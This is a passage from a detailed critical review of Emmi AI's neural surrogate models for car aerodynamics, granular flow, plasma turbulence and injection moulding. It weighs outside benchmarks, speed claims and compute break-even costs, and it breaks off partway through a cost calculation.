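None of the car tests shows that AB-UPT could handle a new kind of vehicle. The test cars are variants of the same bodies as the training cars, and because the data was split at random, most of them closely resemble a car in the training set. A delivery van, a pickup with an open bed or a car with a roof box has features that appear in neither DrivAerML nor SHIFT-SUV. The failures with quarter-size cars and unfamiliar points on the aircraft suggest that the model may be unreliable even with smaller changes.

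This may not matter to a manufacturer with thousands of simulations of its own cars, because its next car often resembles the last. For others, it would be more informative to train the model on sedans and estates and then test it on vans. Researchers now study this problem separately, for example in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (2026).

The tests also don't directly measure agreement with a wind tunnel, because the "true" values all come from solvers, which have errors too. Luminary checked its solver setup against wind tunnel measurements using the quarter-size AeroSUV simulations, which gives some reassurance about the training data, but Emmi trained on the full-size cars, for which Luminary had adjusted the setup. To test a surrogate against reality, researchers would have to compare its predictions with measured drag, preferably for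 pairs of cars that differ by one small change.

Engineers can reduce the risk from a bad prediction by using the surrogate only to give the solver a better starting point. The solver then corrects the predicted flow until it satisfies the equations to a set tolerance. Zafar recommends this role for surrogates in transonic flow, and *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026) tests a similar method on 1,085 cases with unfamiliar wings. This approach protects against the network's errors but not the solver's, and it is slower than using the surrogate alone.

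## Emmi's work on particles, plasma, heat and materials

Emmi said its technology could handle much more than airflow. In 2025, Tech.eu listed thermal analysis and material stress testing among the company's targets. In Emmi's sale announcement, Brandstetter added injection moulding and the real-time stabilisation of power grids. The public evidence for these claims varies a lot. Detailed papers cover flowing grains and fusion plasma, while the public test cases on heat and stress came mostly from other institutions. Emmi published a demo and a few figures on injection moulding, and seems to have published nothing on power grids.

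### Why grains are slow to simulate

The particle model, NeuralDEM, dates from November 2024, a few weeks before Emmi legally existed. Co-author Thomas Lichtenegger writes on his page about *NeuralDEM* that he worked with colleagues from "NXAI (now Emmi AI)". He and two of his five co-authors belonged to JKU's department for particulate flow.

The model imitates the discrete element method (DEM), which treats each contact between grains as a spring with a damper, so the more two grains overlap, the harder they push each other apart. Real grains are so stiff that a collision is over almost at once, and the solver needs many very short time steps to follow it. In the tests in *NeuralDEM* (Alkin, Kronlachner and colleagues, 2024), each step for grains flowing out of a container covered 10 microseconds of simulated time. Forty seconds of flow took 4 million steps, or up to a trillion updates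 for 250,000 grains.

Studies of real processes simulate between a few hundred thousand and a few million grains, while an industrial furnace can contain several orders of magnitude more. Engineers often replace many small grains with one large one, but the time steps remain short.

DEM also needs calibration. The solver requires values such as the friction between two grains, which engineers often don't know. They adjust these values until the simulation reproduces a measurement of the bulk material, such as the slope of a heap. If the material gets damp, they have to recalibrate.

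### Fields instead of grains

Each NeuralDEM step covers at least 1,000 solver steps. Over steps that long, a network can't predict each grain's position accurately, and small errors would soon leave grains inside one another. But engineers usually want to know how fast a container empties or how well two powders mix, not where a particular grain is.

The network therefore predicts fields. For the container, there are three:

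- Occupancy: whether there is material at this point.
- Transport: where the material at this point started.
- Residence time: how long the material takes to leave.

The researchers calculate the useful quantities from these fields. For the outflow, they check the occupancy at all the grains' starting positions. If 200,000 of these positions contain material at one moment and 199,000 a tenth of a second later, about 1,000 grains have left. But the method loses any property of individual grains unless someone designs a field for it.

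### Hoppers and fluidised beds

The researchers tested NeuralDEM on hoppers and fluidised beds. A hopper is a container that empties through an outlet at the bottom. In a fluidised bed, air blows in from below and lifts the grains, so they bubble like a boiling liquid.

| | Hopper | Fluidised bed |
|---|---|---|
| Grains | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Mesh cells for the air | None | 160,000 |
| Training simulations | 800 | 360 |
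| What varied | Outlet slope, friction | Air speed, initial packing |
| Network weights | 50 million | 850 million |
| Duration of the process | 40 s | 3 s |
| Solver's run time | 3 hours on 16 processor cores | 6 hours on 64 processor cores |
| NeuralDEM's run time on one GPU | 1.4 s | 11 s |

The network predicted emptying times for 100 hoppers it had not trained on, with an average error of 0.19 seconds. Its error for the amount of leftover material was about 0.4% of the original filling. It also reproduced funnel flow, in which material from the upper layers sinks through the middle and overtakes the layers below.

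The researchers then replaced the friction between grains with two values from a shear cell, a device that measures how a powder slides under load. The errors rose to 0.40 seconds and 0.66%, which may be an acceptable trade-off for skipping the calibration. But the shear cell was simulated, so the test doesn't show that the method works for a real powder.

The hopper was a fairly easy case because its flow is so regular that the time, the slope and two friction values determine it completely. The network needs no encoder and starts from 32 learned tokens. The slope is the only information it receives about the hopper's shape, so it can't model a hopper of a different design.

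The fluidised bed is much harder. The network predicts how the grains and air will move over the next 0.01 seconds, then uses the result as its next input. Grains and air have separate branches that exchange information at every layer. A third branch predicts the mixing using information from the other two, but it sends nothing back, so an error in the mixing doesn't disturb the flow.

Such a bed is chaotic, so even two solver runs drift apart if the grains start in slightly different positions. Alkin and colleagues therefore compared averages over time. They ran the network for 28 seconds, almost ten times the length of its training sequences, and found that the averages closely matched the solver's. The total amount of solid material stayed nearly constant. The results are encouraging, but the evidence consists mainly of plots, and all the runs used the same reactor. The model also leaves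 out heat and chemical reactions, which are central to many industrial reactors. The researchers acknowledge that both of their cases are smaller and simpler than real industrial processes.

The run times in the table exaggerate the network's advantage because they compare a GPU with ordinary processors. On the same 16 cores as the solver, NeuralDEM took 41 seconds for the hopper, which is about 260 times faster than the solver, compared with 7,700 times faster on the GPU. Part of this gain comes from computing fewer output points. The hopper simulation ran in real time, as the paper's title says, but the fluidised bed took 11 seconds for a 3-second process, about a quarter of real-time speed.

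NeuralDEM is only partly open source, although Emmi announced it as open source in September 2025. According to Emmi's download page, the licence rules out commercial use, and the download contains one test simulation. Researchers have to request the full datasets, so outsiders can run the model but can't readily repeat the whole test.

### Plasma turbulence in five dimensions

A fusion reactor heats hydrogen to hundreds of millions of degrees, turning it into a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. Turbulence carries heat outwards, and this heat flux largely determines whether a reactor design can work.

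In *GyroSwin*, Paischer, Galletti and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict this turbulence. Mistral lists the paper among Emmi's published work, but it is mostly public research. The team came from JKU and the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and a British fusion research programme funded the work. Only Brandstetter gave Emmi as an affiliation.

A plasma can contain more than 10²⁰ particles, too many to track one by one. Physicists instead use a distribution function f, which describes how many particles are at each place with each velocity. Position has three dimensions and velocity another three, which makes six. But the particles circle quickly around the magnetic field lines, and their exact position on the circle hardly matters. Averaging over it leaves five dimensions: three for position, one for the speed along the field line and one for the strength of the circling motion. The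 resulting gyrokinetic equation has the form

∂f/∂t + L(f) + v·∇f = S

L(f) stands for the motion along the field lines and the effects of the magnetic field, and S for collisions. The velocity v is a drift caused by the plasma's own electric field, which depends on f, so the term v·∇f multiplies f by itself, much like the difficult term in the Navier-Stokes equations. This term also takes the most computation.

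Physicists often save computing time by using quasilinear models, which drop this term. These models calculate how fast waves of each length would grow on their own, then use a fitted formula to estimate how strong the turbulence becomes. *5D Neural Surrogates for Nonlinear Gyrokinetic Simulations of Plasma Turbulence* (2025), an earlier paper on the same problem, points out that each formula fits only certain types of turbulence. Quasilinear models also miss zonal flows, which are bands of moving plasma that break up the eddies and limit the turbulence.

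### How GyroSwin handles the five dimensions

The solver's grid has 32 × 8 × 16 × 85 × 32 points, or about 11 million. GyroSwin groups neighbouring points into patches and turns these into 4,352 tokens. It adapts the Swin Transformer, a design for images that applies attention only within small windows. In GyroSwin, each token exchanges information with the others in its window of 288 tokens. The next layer shifts the windows by half their width, so information gradually spreads across the whole grid.

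One branch of the network predicts the distribution one step ahead. A second predicts the electric potential, which has only three dimensions because it is a sum over all velocities. A layer imitates this sum by using attention to combine the tokens for different velocities at the same place. Another output predicts the heat flux. The researchers also gave the zonal flow its own input channels to distinguish it from the rest of the turbulence.

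### Heat flux against simpler models

The researchers ran 255 simulations with different temperature and density gradients and magnetic field settings, and used 11 for the final test. Five of the 11 lay outside the range of the training data. The table gives the root mean square error in the heat flux, in the solver's units.

| Model | Training simulations | Error within the range | Error outside the range |
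|---|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear model | 48 | 89 | 95 |
| Gaussian process regression | 48 | 44 | 59 |
| GyroSwin | 48 | 47 | 59 |
| GyroSwin, small | 241 | 16 | 17 |
| GyroSwin, large | 241 | 18 | 26 |

A model that always predicted no heat flux would have an error of about 120. Four other neural networks, including Transolver, did no better, because the turbulence in their predictions died out.

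GyroSwin clearly beat the quasilinear model, but with equal data, so did Gaussian process regression. This standard statistical method estimates the heat flux directly from four plasma settings, without simulating turbulence. The researchers did not retrain the regression on the 241 simulations, so it is unclear how much of GyroSwin's later improvement came from its design and how much from five times as much data. The quasilinear model would probably have gained little from more data, since it has only one fitted factor.

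Much of GyroSwin's accuracy on heat flux also depends on an output trained to predict heat flux directly. In the experiments with 48 simulations, the error within the range was 116 without this output and 47 with it. An accurate heat flux prediction therefore doesn't prove that the network predicts the turbulence itself correctly.

The better argument for GyroSwin is that it shows where the heat flux comes from, which regression can't do. The large model's breakdown of the flux by wavelength correlated at about 0.9 with the solver's, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the quasilinear model. GyroSwin also predicts zonal flows, but Paischer and colleagues report that it usually overestimated the flows' strength and got the pattern entirely wrong in some test cases.

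GyroSwin is about a thousand times faster than the solver, but its errors build up as it uses its own predictions as input for the next step. The large model's predictions kept a correlation of at least 0.1 with the solver's for about 110 steps, but 0.1 is a very weak correlation. The training simulations also used a simplified treatment of electrons and covered only turbulence driven by differences in ion temperature, so the results don't extend to other kinds of turbulence.

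### Heat and material stress

The main published results on heat and stress are in *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with four public datasets. The team worked at JKU and the Linz Center of Mechatronics, and again only Brandstetter also listed Emmi as an affiliation.

The benchmark tests how well networks predict cases outside their training range, such as thicker metal slabs. The networks received descriptions of the new cases during training but no solver results for them. The researchers tried several methods that use these descriptions to adapt the network. The last column gives the lowest normalised error on the new cases at medium difficulty, averaged over all predicted quantities.

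| Dataset | Simulations | Average mesh points | Best network | Error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling of metal slabs | 5,000 | 508 | GraphSAGE | 0.20 |
| Sheet metal forming | 4,000 | 9,080 | Transolver | 0.06 |
| Stress in a motor's rotor | 3,195 | 4,846 | Transolver | 0.04 |
| Air cooling of a heat sink | 512 | 4.4 million | PointNet | 0.37 |

UPT was included only in the test on heat sinks, which are blocks of metal fins that carry heat away from electronics. Within the training range, its error was 0.18, almost the same as Transolver's. On new heat sinks, the adaptation methods reduced UPT's error from 0.56 to 0.41, which was still slightly higher than Transolver's and PointNet's.

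UPT's error for temperature along a line through the heat sink is much lower, at 2.3%. But if this percentage refers to temperatures in kelvins, as is usual for this solver, the error at 330 K is nearly 8 degrees, which could matter to someone deciding whether a chip will overheat.

The benchmark has no stress results for UPT or AB-UPT, but it shows that surrogates can predict stress well, at least in two dimensions and on small meshes. It also shows that average error can be misleading. In sheet metal forming, adaptation lowered Transolver's average error but raised its error for stress along the centre line, which engineers use in practice, from about 0.03 to 0.13. Emmi's team published its own model for deforming structures, a crash model, only after the sale.

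### Injection moulding

In injection moulding, a machine presses molten plastic into a mould through openings called gates. The plastic becomes less viscous as it flows faster and more viscous as it cools. If the front of the flow freezes too early, the part is incomplete.

Emmi built a model of this process, NeuralMould, with the German simulation software company SIMCON. According to the February announcement, Emmi AI's *NeuralMould* (2026), the model was trained on more than a million simulations across thousands of materials. If so, this was by far Emmi's largest known training set. The product page, also titled *NeuralMould*, describes the network as a variant of AB-UPT with a built-in rule that conserves the flow rate. Users choose the mould, the material and the gates, and the network predicts pressure, temperature and shear rate over time.

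Emmi linked no paper or dataset to the model, so the only evidence of its accuracy is the company's own claims. On the product page, Emmi claims "consistent 5% relative errors" but doesn't specify the quantity or the test cases. It also mentions more than 1,000 tested products from real companies, which would be a substantial test if Emmi had published the results. The speed figures are inconsistent, since Emmi claims a speedup of 200 times, but reducing 30 to 60 minutes to 1 or 2 seconds would be at least 900 times faster.

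SIMCON provides some support, because it turned the model into a product for its own customers and opened a free preview to anyone. It isn't a neutral source, though, because it sells the product. SIMCON claims speedups of up to 1,000 times, but it recommends the network only for early design and keeps its conventional solver for the final check. At launch, the product also did not predict shrinkage or warping, which determine whether the finished part has the right shape.

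### Power grids

The claim about power grids has no published support. Brandstetter's sentence about them in the sale announcement gives no method, partner or result, and Mistral's list of Emmi's research, published eight days later, doesn't mention them. Emmi may have done confidential work on grids for a customer.

Emmi also mentioned reference models for power transformers, but a model of one transformer would not show whether a whole grid remains stable. Grid stability depends on how the many generators and consumers react to one another through the lines between them. This is a different kind of problem from predicting pressure or temperature throughout a space, so the results on cars or grains provide little evidence about it.

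### How much of the design carries over

Brandstetter (2026) wrote in *Building the Frontier Lab for Industrial Engineering* that Emmi's approaches "generalize across engineering verticals with minimal structural intervention". Mistral AI also claims that the same class of model transfers between fields after retraining or fine-tuning. The published designs only partly support this.

| Case | Taken from UPT or AB-UPT | Added or replaced |
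|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Decoder | Learned tokens instead of an encoder, three special output fields |
| Fluidised bed | Supernodes, decoder | Linked branches for grains, air and mixing |
| Plasma | No specific component | Windowed attention on a grid, sums over velocity, zonal flow channels |
| Heat sink | UPT as a whole | Inputs for the operating conditions |
| Injection moulding | AB-UPT | Conservation of flow rate, other changes unpublished |

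The decoder seems to be the easiest part to reuse on different problems, since it works in much the same way for the pressure on a car as for the origin of a grain.

"Minimal" doesn't describe the work on grains or plasma, though. For grains, the researchers needed to know how hoppers and reactors work to decide which fields could replace individual particles. For plasma, they used a different type of transformer. Mistral's claim still holds if "the same class of model" means transformers in general, but then it is too broad for a customer to learn much from it.

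A fair test would train one unchanged network on each kind of physics and compare it with specialised models. The heat sink benchmark comes closest, and there UPT was competitive but not the best. The published results also don't show that training on one kind of physics helps with another. Each model learned from its own simulations, from a few hundred for plasma to a reported million for injection moulding. A manufacturer with a new kind of process would therefore probably need a new set of simulations, even if the network needed few changes.

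## Tests of the car model by outside researchers

The most detailed outside test of AB-UPT is CarBench, a benchmark that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Toyota Research Institute published in December 2025 and have since revised. A trained network supplied by AB-UPT's developers beat ten other models. But when the benchmark team trained the same design itself, the resulting network performed only about as well as Transolver, an established competitor.

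### Eleven models on 1,154 cars

Elrefaie and colleagues used DrivAerNet++, the large RANS dataset with rotating wheels. They trained the networks on 5,819 cars, then used them to predict the pressure at 10,000 surface points on each of 1,154 others. The cars were estates, fastbacks and notchbacks (saloons with a separate boot). The test used a small version of AB-UPT, which has 6 million weights and works only on the surface.

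The table shows seven of the eleven models, plus the retrained AB-UPT. OpenFOAM gives pressure divided by air density, so the unit is m²/s² rather than pascals. At an air density of 1.2 kg/m³, the supplied AB-UPT's mean error of 10.8 m²/s² is about 13 pascals.

| Model | Relative L2 error | Mean absolute error (m²/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, supplied by its developers | 0.1358 | 10.81 |
| TransolverLarge | 0.1457 | 12.18 |
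| Transolver | 0.1503 | 12.75 |
| AB-UPT, retrained by the benchmark team | 0.1539 | 12.57 |
| Transolver++ | 0.1573 | 13.65 |
| TripNet | 0.1608 | 13.30 |
| PointTransformer | 0.1909 | 17.05 |
| PointNet | 0.3803 | 31.12 |

The 13.6% error is much higher than the 3.8% that Emmi reported on DrivAerML, but the datasets differ too much for a direct comparison. DrivAerNet++ has far more varied cars, and pressure around a spinning wheel is hard to predict. A few extreme points also have a large effect on the L2 error. When Elrefaie and colleagues discarded the worst 0.01% of points for Transolver, its mean squared error fell by 16%. At a typical point, the supplied AB-UPT was off by about 6%.

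It was more accurate than TransolverLarge on 88.6% of the test cars, or about 1,020 of the 1,154, so its lead does not depend on a few cars. The team also resampled the test cars 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the errors each time. This gave a margin of error of about ±0.0025 for each model, much smaller than the gap of 0.0099 between them.

Elrefaie and colleagues estimate that with only 50 test cars, as in Emmi's DrivAerML tests, the margin would have been about ±0.012, which is larger than the gap. The margin is probably narrower for DrivAerML, though, because its cars are more alike.

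### The retrained AB-UPT

The first result came from a checkpoint that Johannes Brandstetter and Richard Kurle, two of AB-UPT's authors, had shared with the benchmark team. Elrefaie and colleagues ran the evaluation themselves and measured an error of 0.1358. For the revised paper, they also trained the same network from random starting weights, using only the official training cars. Its error was 0.1539, 13% higher.

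TransolverLarge was ahead of both Transolver and the retrained AB-UPT on both measures. The retrained AB-UPT ranked behind Transolver on one measure but had a slightly lower mean absolute error, so it is fairest to call those two equal.

In the supplement, Elrefaie and colleagues write that they followed the documented training settings "as closely as possible", and conclude that AB-UPT's strong performance does not depend entirely on the supplied checkpoint. They do not say why the checkpoint performed better or which data its developers trained it on.

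Extra training data is one possible cause. If the developers had first trained the network on another car dataset, or had included the validation cars, it would have had an advantage over the other models. Nothing in the paper suggests that the network was trained on the test cars, but the benchmark team can vouch only for its own training runs.

The retrained AB-UPT may also have needed longer training, or a training setting that the documentation left out. It went through the training cars 30 times, compared with 241 for Transolver and 294 for TransolverLarge.

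Chance alone is a less likely explanation. The team unintentionally trained Transolver twice with identical settings, because an option meant to remove one of the inputs had no effect. The mean absolute errors of those two runs differed by 1.7%, while those of the two AB-UPT networks differed by 16%. One repeated run of another model is weak evidence, but the gap between 1.7% and 16% is large.

The 0.1358 score shows how well AB-UPT can do on these cars when its own developers prepare it, which is useful to a manufacturer that would hire Mistral to train the model. It is weak evidence that the design itself is better, because the training differed and the data may have too. A competent outside team scored 0.1539 with known data. Someone who downloads the code and trains the model alone should expect a score closer to this, although more tuning might improve it.

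Training choices matter about as much as the choice among these designs. In another experiment, Elrefaie and colleagues trained nine models, not including AB-UPT, with the same procedure and 100 passes through the data. TransolverLarge's error rose from 0.1457 to 0.1557, an increase as large as the original gap between its error and that of the supplied AB-UPT. The errors of all three Transolver models ended up within 0.001 of one another.

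### Predicting the whole surface

An engineer needs the pressure over the whole car, not just at 10,000 points, to calculate its drag. Elrefaie and colleagues therefore also tested the models on the full 487,846-point surface mesh of one estate car. They took each network's predictions at 10,000 points and interpolated the rest.

| Relative L2 error, one car | 10,000 points | Full mesh, interpolated |
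|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT, supplied | 0.136 | 0.291 |
| Transolver | 0.150 | 0.294 |
| TransolverLarge | 0.161 | 0.300 |

The error roughly doubled for all three, and the differences between them nearly disappeared. Interpolation probably caused most of this. If its error is independent of the network's, the squares of the two add up:

0.291² ≈ 0.136² + 0.257²

0.294² ≈ 0.150² + 0.253²

Interpolation would then have contributed about 0.25 for both AB-UPT and Transolver, which is more than either network's own error. This test is therefore weak evidence of which network is better.

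AB-UPT doesn't need the interpolation, because its anchors let it predict all 487,846 values in batches without the batching affecting any of them. Transolver instead sorts the points into a few dozen groups, called slices, and computes attention between the slices. Every point in a batch helps to form the slices, so the prediction at one point can depend on which other points are in the batch.

In the first version of the paper, Elrefaie and colleagues used only interpolation, because the models' different memory limits would have made batches inconsistent. The revision adds a patchwise test, in which the networks predict the full mesh piece by piece. AB-UPT is normally used this way. Transolver computes its slices separately for each piece, none of which contains the whole car.

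The advantage grows with the size of the mesh. Transolver can handle half a million points at once on a large GPU, and needs 37 GB of memory to train at that size, but the 8.8 million surface cells of a DrivAerML car would be far too many. AB-UPT is no longer the only model that solves this problem. *Transolver-3*, from Tsinghua University, describes a successor to Transolver that builds its slices from the complete mesh in chunks, stores them, and then uses them to predict the value at any point.

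### Limits of the benchmark

Elrefaie and colleagues trained each model only once, so their error margins reflect the choice of test cars but not variation between training runs. They tested predictions of surface pressure, but not of drag, lift or any quantity in the surrounding air. Pressure causes 80% to 90% of a typical car's drag, so it is the right surface quantity to test first. Every simulation used the same air speed. A perfect score would have meant agreement with a RANS solver, whose results differ from wind tunnel measurements by up to 5%.

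The benchmark is also not completely independent of Emmi. The team thanks Kurle in the acknowledgments for feedback on benchmarking methods and model evaluation. That feedback could have favoured AB-UPT slightly, for example through the choice of measures. But the team published a retraining result that is unflattering to AB-UPT, and it marks the supplied checkpoint with an asterisk throughout the revised paper. Elrefaie had also helped develop two of the competing models, TripNet and RegDGCNN, and both finished well behind.

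### New types of car

The same paper contains a harder test, in which a network trains on some body types and then predicts the pressure on another. It covers only Transolver and Transolver++. AB-UPT was available just as a finished checkpoint when the team planned these experiments, so they couldn't retrain it on selected types. These are Transolver's results:

| Trained on | Tested on | Training cars | Relative L2 error |
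|---|---|---|---|
| Estates and fastbacks | Notchbacks | 5,248 | 0.17 |
| Fastbacks and notchbacks | Estates | 5,376 | 0.24 |
| Fastbacks | Estates and notchbacks | 4,224 | 0.25 |
| Estates | Fastbacks and notchbacks | 1,024 | 0.40 |
| Estates and notchbacks | Fastbacks | 2,176 | 0.49 |

Transolver's error was 0.15 when the training set included all three types. Elrefaie and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the number of training cars. That can't fully explain them, because the network trained on 1,024 estates did no worse than the one trained on 2,176 cars, and both were tested mostly on fastbacks. Adding training cars apparently helped little when their shapes differed from those in the test set.

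AB-UPT is also a transformer and learns from the same kind of data, so it would probably have trouble with unfamiliar car bodies too, but these figures don't measure how much.

Seunghwan Keum and Alok Warey of General Motors tested AB-UPT directly in *Adapting Automotive Aerodynamics Surrogates to New Vehicle Families via Transfer Learning*. They trained it on 411 simulations of four vehicle families, then adapted it to a fifth with 20 simulations. They repeated this with each of the five families as the new one and compared three adaptation methods.

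The simplest method, full fine-tuning, continues training all the weights. With 61 million weights and 20 examples, the training became unstable, and R² for the drag force was 0.40. Lightweight fine-tuning keeps most of the network fixed and trains only the last layers. Its R² was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. Keum and Warey conclude that the fixed geometry encoder could not represent the new shapes.

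The third method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), worked much better. It leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 400 rows and 400 columns, for example, B could have 400 rows and 8 columns, and A 8 rows and 400 columns. Training then adjusts 6,400 numbers instead of 160,000. LoRA can change every layer, including the geometry encoder, but only in a limited way, so the model is less likely to memorise the 20 examples. The adapted model reached an R² of 0.85 and outperformed networks trained from scratch on three times as many simulations of the new family.

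An R² of 0.85 means a typical error of about 39% of the standard deviation in drag, or nearly 8 counts if the standard deviation is 20 counts. This is accurate enough to separate clearly better designs from worse ones, but not to guide fine adjustments late in development.

The study also qualifies Emmi's results on research cars. Keum and Warey report that AB-UPT's original settings "did not meet the accuracy requirements" for complex production vehicles, so they made the network wider and deeper. Their decision to enlarge the design speaks in its favour, but manufacturers may not be able to use the published configuration unchanged. The adaptation failed badly unless the new vehicles' coordinates were scaled exactly as in the original training.

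### Comparisons by developers of competing models

Most other outside results come from papers that present a new model, and AB-UPT usually performs slightly worse than that model. The developers of these new models have the same incentive to favour their own design as Emmi's researchers had.

The broadest of these comparisons is in *Transolver-3*. The table gives relative L2 errors in per cent for two car datasets.

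| Dataset and quantity | AB-UPT | Transolver | Transolver++ | Transolver-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AhmedML, surface pressure | 3.97 | 3.20 | 3.47 | 2.96 |
| AhmedML, surface friction | 5.60 | 4.85 | 5.06 | 4.81 |
| AhmedML, air velocity | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.60 |
| AhmedML, air pressure | 2.07 | 2.41 | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| DrivAerML, surface pressure | 3.82 | 4.81 | 4.12 | 3.71 |
| DrivAerML, surface friction | 7.29 | 8.95 | 6.42 | 5.85 |
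| DrivAerML, air velocity | 5.93 | 6.78 | 4.70 | 4.14 |
| DrivAerML, air pressure | 6.08 | 7.74 | 6.70 | 5.72 |

AB-UPT came first on AhmedML in Emmi's tests, but in this table the original Transolver beats it on three of four quantities. The Tsinghua group developed Transolver and may know better than Emmi how to train it. The table also includes Transolver++, which Emmi's researchers left out of their comparison. Transolver++ beats AB-UPT on friction and velocity for DrivAerML, but not on either kind of pressure.

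The Tsinghua group evidently copied Emmi's DrivAerML scores for surface pressure, friction and velocity, since its values for AB-UPT and Transolver match Emmi's to the last digit. The DrivAerML figures therefore do not confirm Emmi's own scores. The group also used a different random choice of test cars, which makes the small difference between 3.71% and 3.82% hard to interpret. The paper gives AB-UPT's R² on DrivAerML as 0.963 for drag and 0.975 for lift. The drag figure corresponds to a typical error of about a fifth of the standard deviation in drag, which is good but hardly "near-perfect", as Emmi's researchers had described the result.

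*CANTO* (2026), which introduces another transformer, also takes its AB-UPT results for DrivAerML and AhmedML from Emmi's paper. On DrivAerML, the two models perform about equally, with AB-UPT slightly better on surface pressure and CANTO slightly better on air velocity. The result for WindsorML, another car dataset, is more informative because CANTO's developers trained AB-UPT on it themselves. CANTO's surface pressure error was 5.5% lower than AB-UPT's. They also trained AB-UPT on data for aircraft with flaps and slats extended for landing, and CANTO again had the lowest error for every quantity.

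*Distance-Aware Attention and Wall-Distance Expert Routing for Transformer-Based 3D Flow Prediction* tested several models on a subset of 50 DrivAerML simulations, with the same training and test cars for each. AB-UPT's surface pressure error was 6.9%, and the paper calls it "already competitive with the other surrogates" at that dataset size. Transolver took more than 1.5 times as long to train. The results are useful support from outside Emmi, though the researchers had reason to think well of AB-UPT because they built their own model on it. Their model lowered AB-UPT's errors by up to 12.5%.

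In *SMART*, researchers at the University of Stuttgart examined how much AB-UPT depends on the simulation mesh. They found that removing the mesh barely changed its errors on cars but more than doubled them for the air around the SHIFT-Wing aircraft. This agrees with Emmi's finding that the mesh reveals where the shocks are. It also means that published scores for the standard version are a more reliable guide to its performance on new cars than on new aircraft.

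Outside researchers disagree about whether AB-UPT needs simulation data for the surrounding air. *FSAN* (2026) presents a model that uses only surface data and did slightly better than AB-UPT on 1,000 of Emmi's wing simulations. It describes the roughly 5 terabytes of air data in that dataset as a drawback of using AB-UPT. But the benchmark team and General Motors both trained AB-UPT on surface data only. *Ground-Wing* compared training with and without air data on wings near the ground and concluded that AB-UPT's surface accuracy comes from its design, not from the air data. A manufacturer that wants only drag and surface pressure could therefore probably train AB-UPT without storing air data for every car.

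## Speed, savings and use in industry

When Emmi raised its seed money in 2025, Dennis Just told Tech.eu that simulations that used to take "days or weeks now run in seconds". This is roughly true when a trained network predicts the flow around a car much like the ones it trained on. The comparison leaves out the simulations needed to train the network, which can account for nearly all of the computing time.

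### How long a prediction takes

"Days" is fair for the most accurate method that car makers use routinely, since a typical DrivAerML run took about 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores. The same run can take weeks on a smaller computer, and would need about 40 days on a workstation with 64 cores. RANS runs, which remain the industry standard, finish within a few hours.

Emmi AI's figures also support the claim that predictions take "seconds". AB-UPT needs 0.6 seconds to predict the forces on an aircraft and under 34 seconds for a complete sport utility vehicle mesh of 45 million cells (Emmi AI, 2025). Mistral AI promises engineers "thousands of design variants" in the time of one simulation. This is consistent with the timings for the prediction step alone, since a 40-hour simulation takes about 4,200 times as long as a 34-second prediction.

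Emmi AI also advertises "1000x" on its homepage, but the figure means little because the page doesn't name the model, solver or hardware. SIMCON, for example, claims speedups of up to 1,000 times for the injection moulding model it developed with Emmi. The University of Augsburg's *Using AI to achieve the ideal injection-moulded component* (2026) describes a rival tool that combines classical physics models with AI and is up to 100 times faster than standard software. Both tools return results within seconds, so much of the tenfold difference probably comes from the conventional simulations each team chose for comparison.

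### The problem of weak baselines

Comparing a neural network with a slow solver exaggerates the network's speed advantage. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a conventional method. In 76 of them, the researchers claimed to beat the conventional method, but 60 of those 76 papers used an unfairly weak method for the comparison.

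McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules:

- Compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal run time. A solver can run faster on a coarser mesh, so it is unfair to time it at full accuracy against a network that is off by several per cent.
- Compare with an efficient solver for the problem in question.

They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the solver beat the network in seven. One of the seven was a 2022 network that Brandstetter and two colleagues had presented as better than the state of the art. It was about 1,000 times slower than the better solver. The test problems were simple one-dimensional equations, which a good solver can handle very quickly.

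The review also found signs that researchers rarely publish failures. In a sample of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones.

The review did not cover Emmi's models, because its search for papers ended in April 2023, before UPT existed. It also excluded RANS, large-eddy simulation and mixtures of gas and particles, so it would have left out Emmi's car, aircraft and fluidised bed models even if they had been available. The two rules are still sensible for newer work, and Emmi's headline speed comparisons don't fully meet either.

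The 40 hours are for a solver run at full resolution. AB-UPT's surface pressure error on DrivAerML is about 4%, so a comparison at equal accuracy might allow a coarser, faster run. With cells four times as wide, the solver would need 64 times fewer cells and about a quarter of the time steps, and would take around nine minutes on the same 1,536 cores. Its accuracy would probably suffer badly, because only about two layers of cells, instead of seven, would cover the slow air next to the bodywork. Even that run would use far more computation than half a minute on one GPU.

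The choice of solver matters more. DrivAerML's solver ran on ordinary processors, while solvers written for GPUs typically cut the run time by a factor of ten, according to *Fluid Intelligence* by Ashton and colleagues. The paper's cost estimates assume that one modern GPU could finish a large-eddy simulation with 500 million cells in about 6.5 hours, nearly 700 times as long as AB-UPT's 34 seconds. The meshes and GPUs differ, so this ratio is rough, but it is much fairer than a comparison with old hardware.

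Better baselines therefore shrink Emmi's speed advantage but don't reverse it. Solvers take so long to simulate three-dimensional turbulent flow that a network can save a lot of time, which wasn't the case for the one-dimensional problems of 2022.

McGreivy and Hakim make another objection that is harder to answer. They argue that a surrogate is useful only if it reduces the total cost of the work, including generating the data and training the network.

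### When a surrogate saves compute

Suppose a manufacturer runs N simulations to train and test a network. Each costs C, training costs T, and each prediction costs c. Evaluating K new designs then costs KC with the solver and NC + T + Kc with the surrogate. The surrogate is cheaper if

NC + T + Kc < KC

which means

K > (NC + T) / (C − c)

DrivAerML has 484 simulations with results, at Emmi's estimate of about $2,000 each. Training AB-UPT on them took about seven hours on one GPU. At $8 an hour, the price that *Fluid Intelligence* assumes for a newer GPU, that is $56. A prediction of 34 seconds costs less than 8 cents. Inserting these values gives

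K > (484 × 2,000 + 56) / (2,000 − 0.08) ≈ 484

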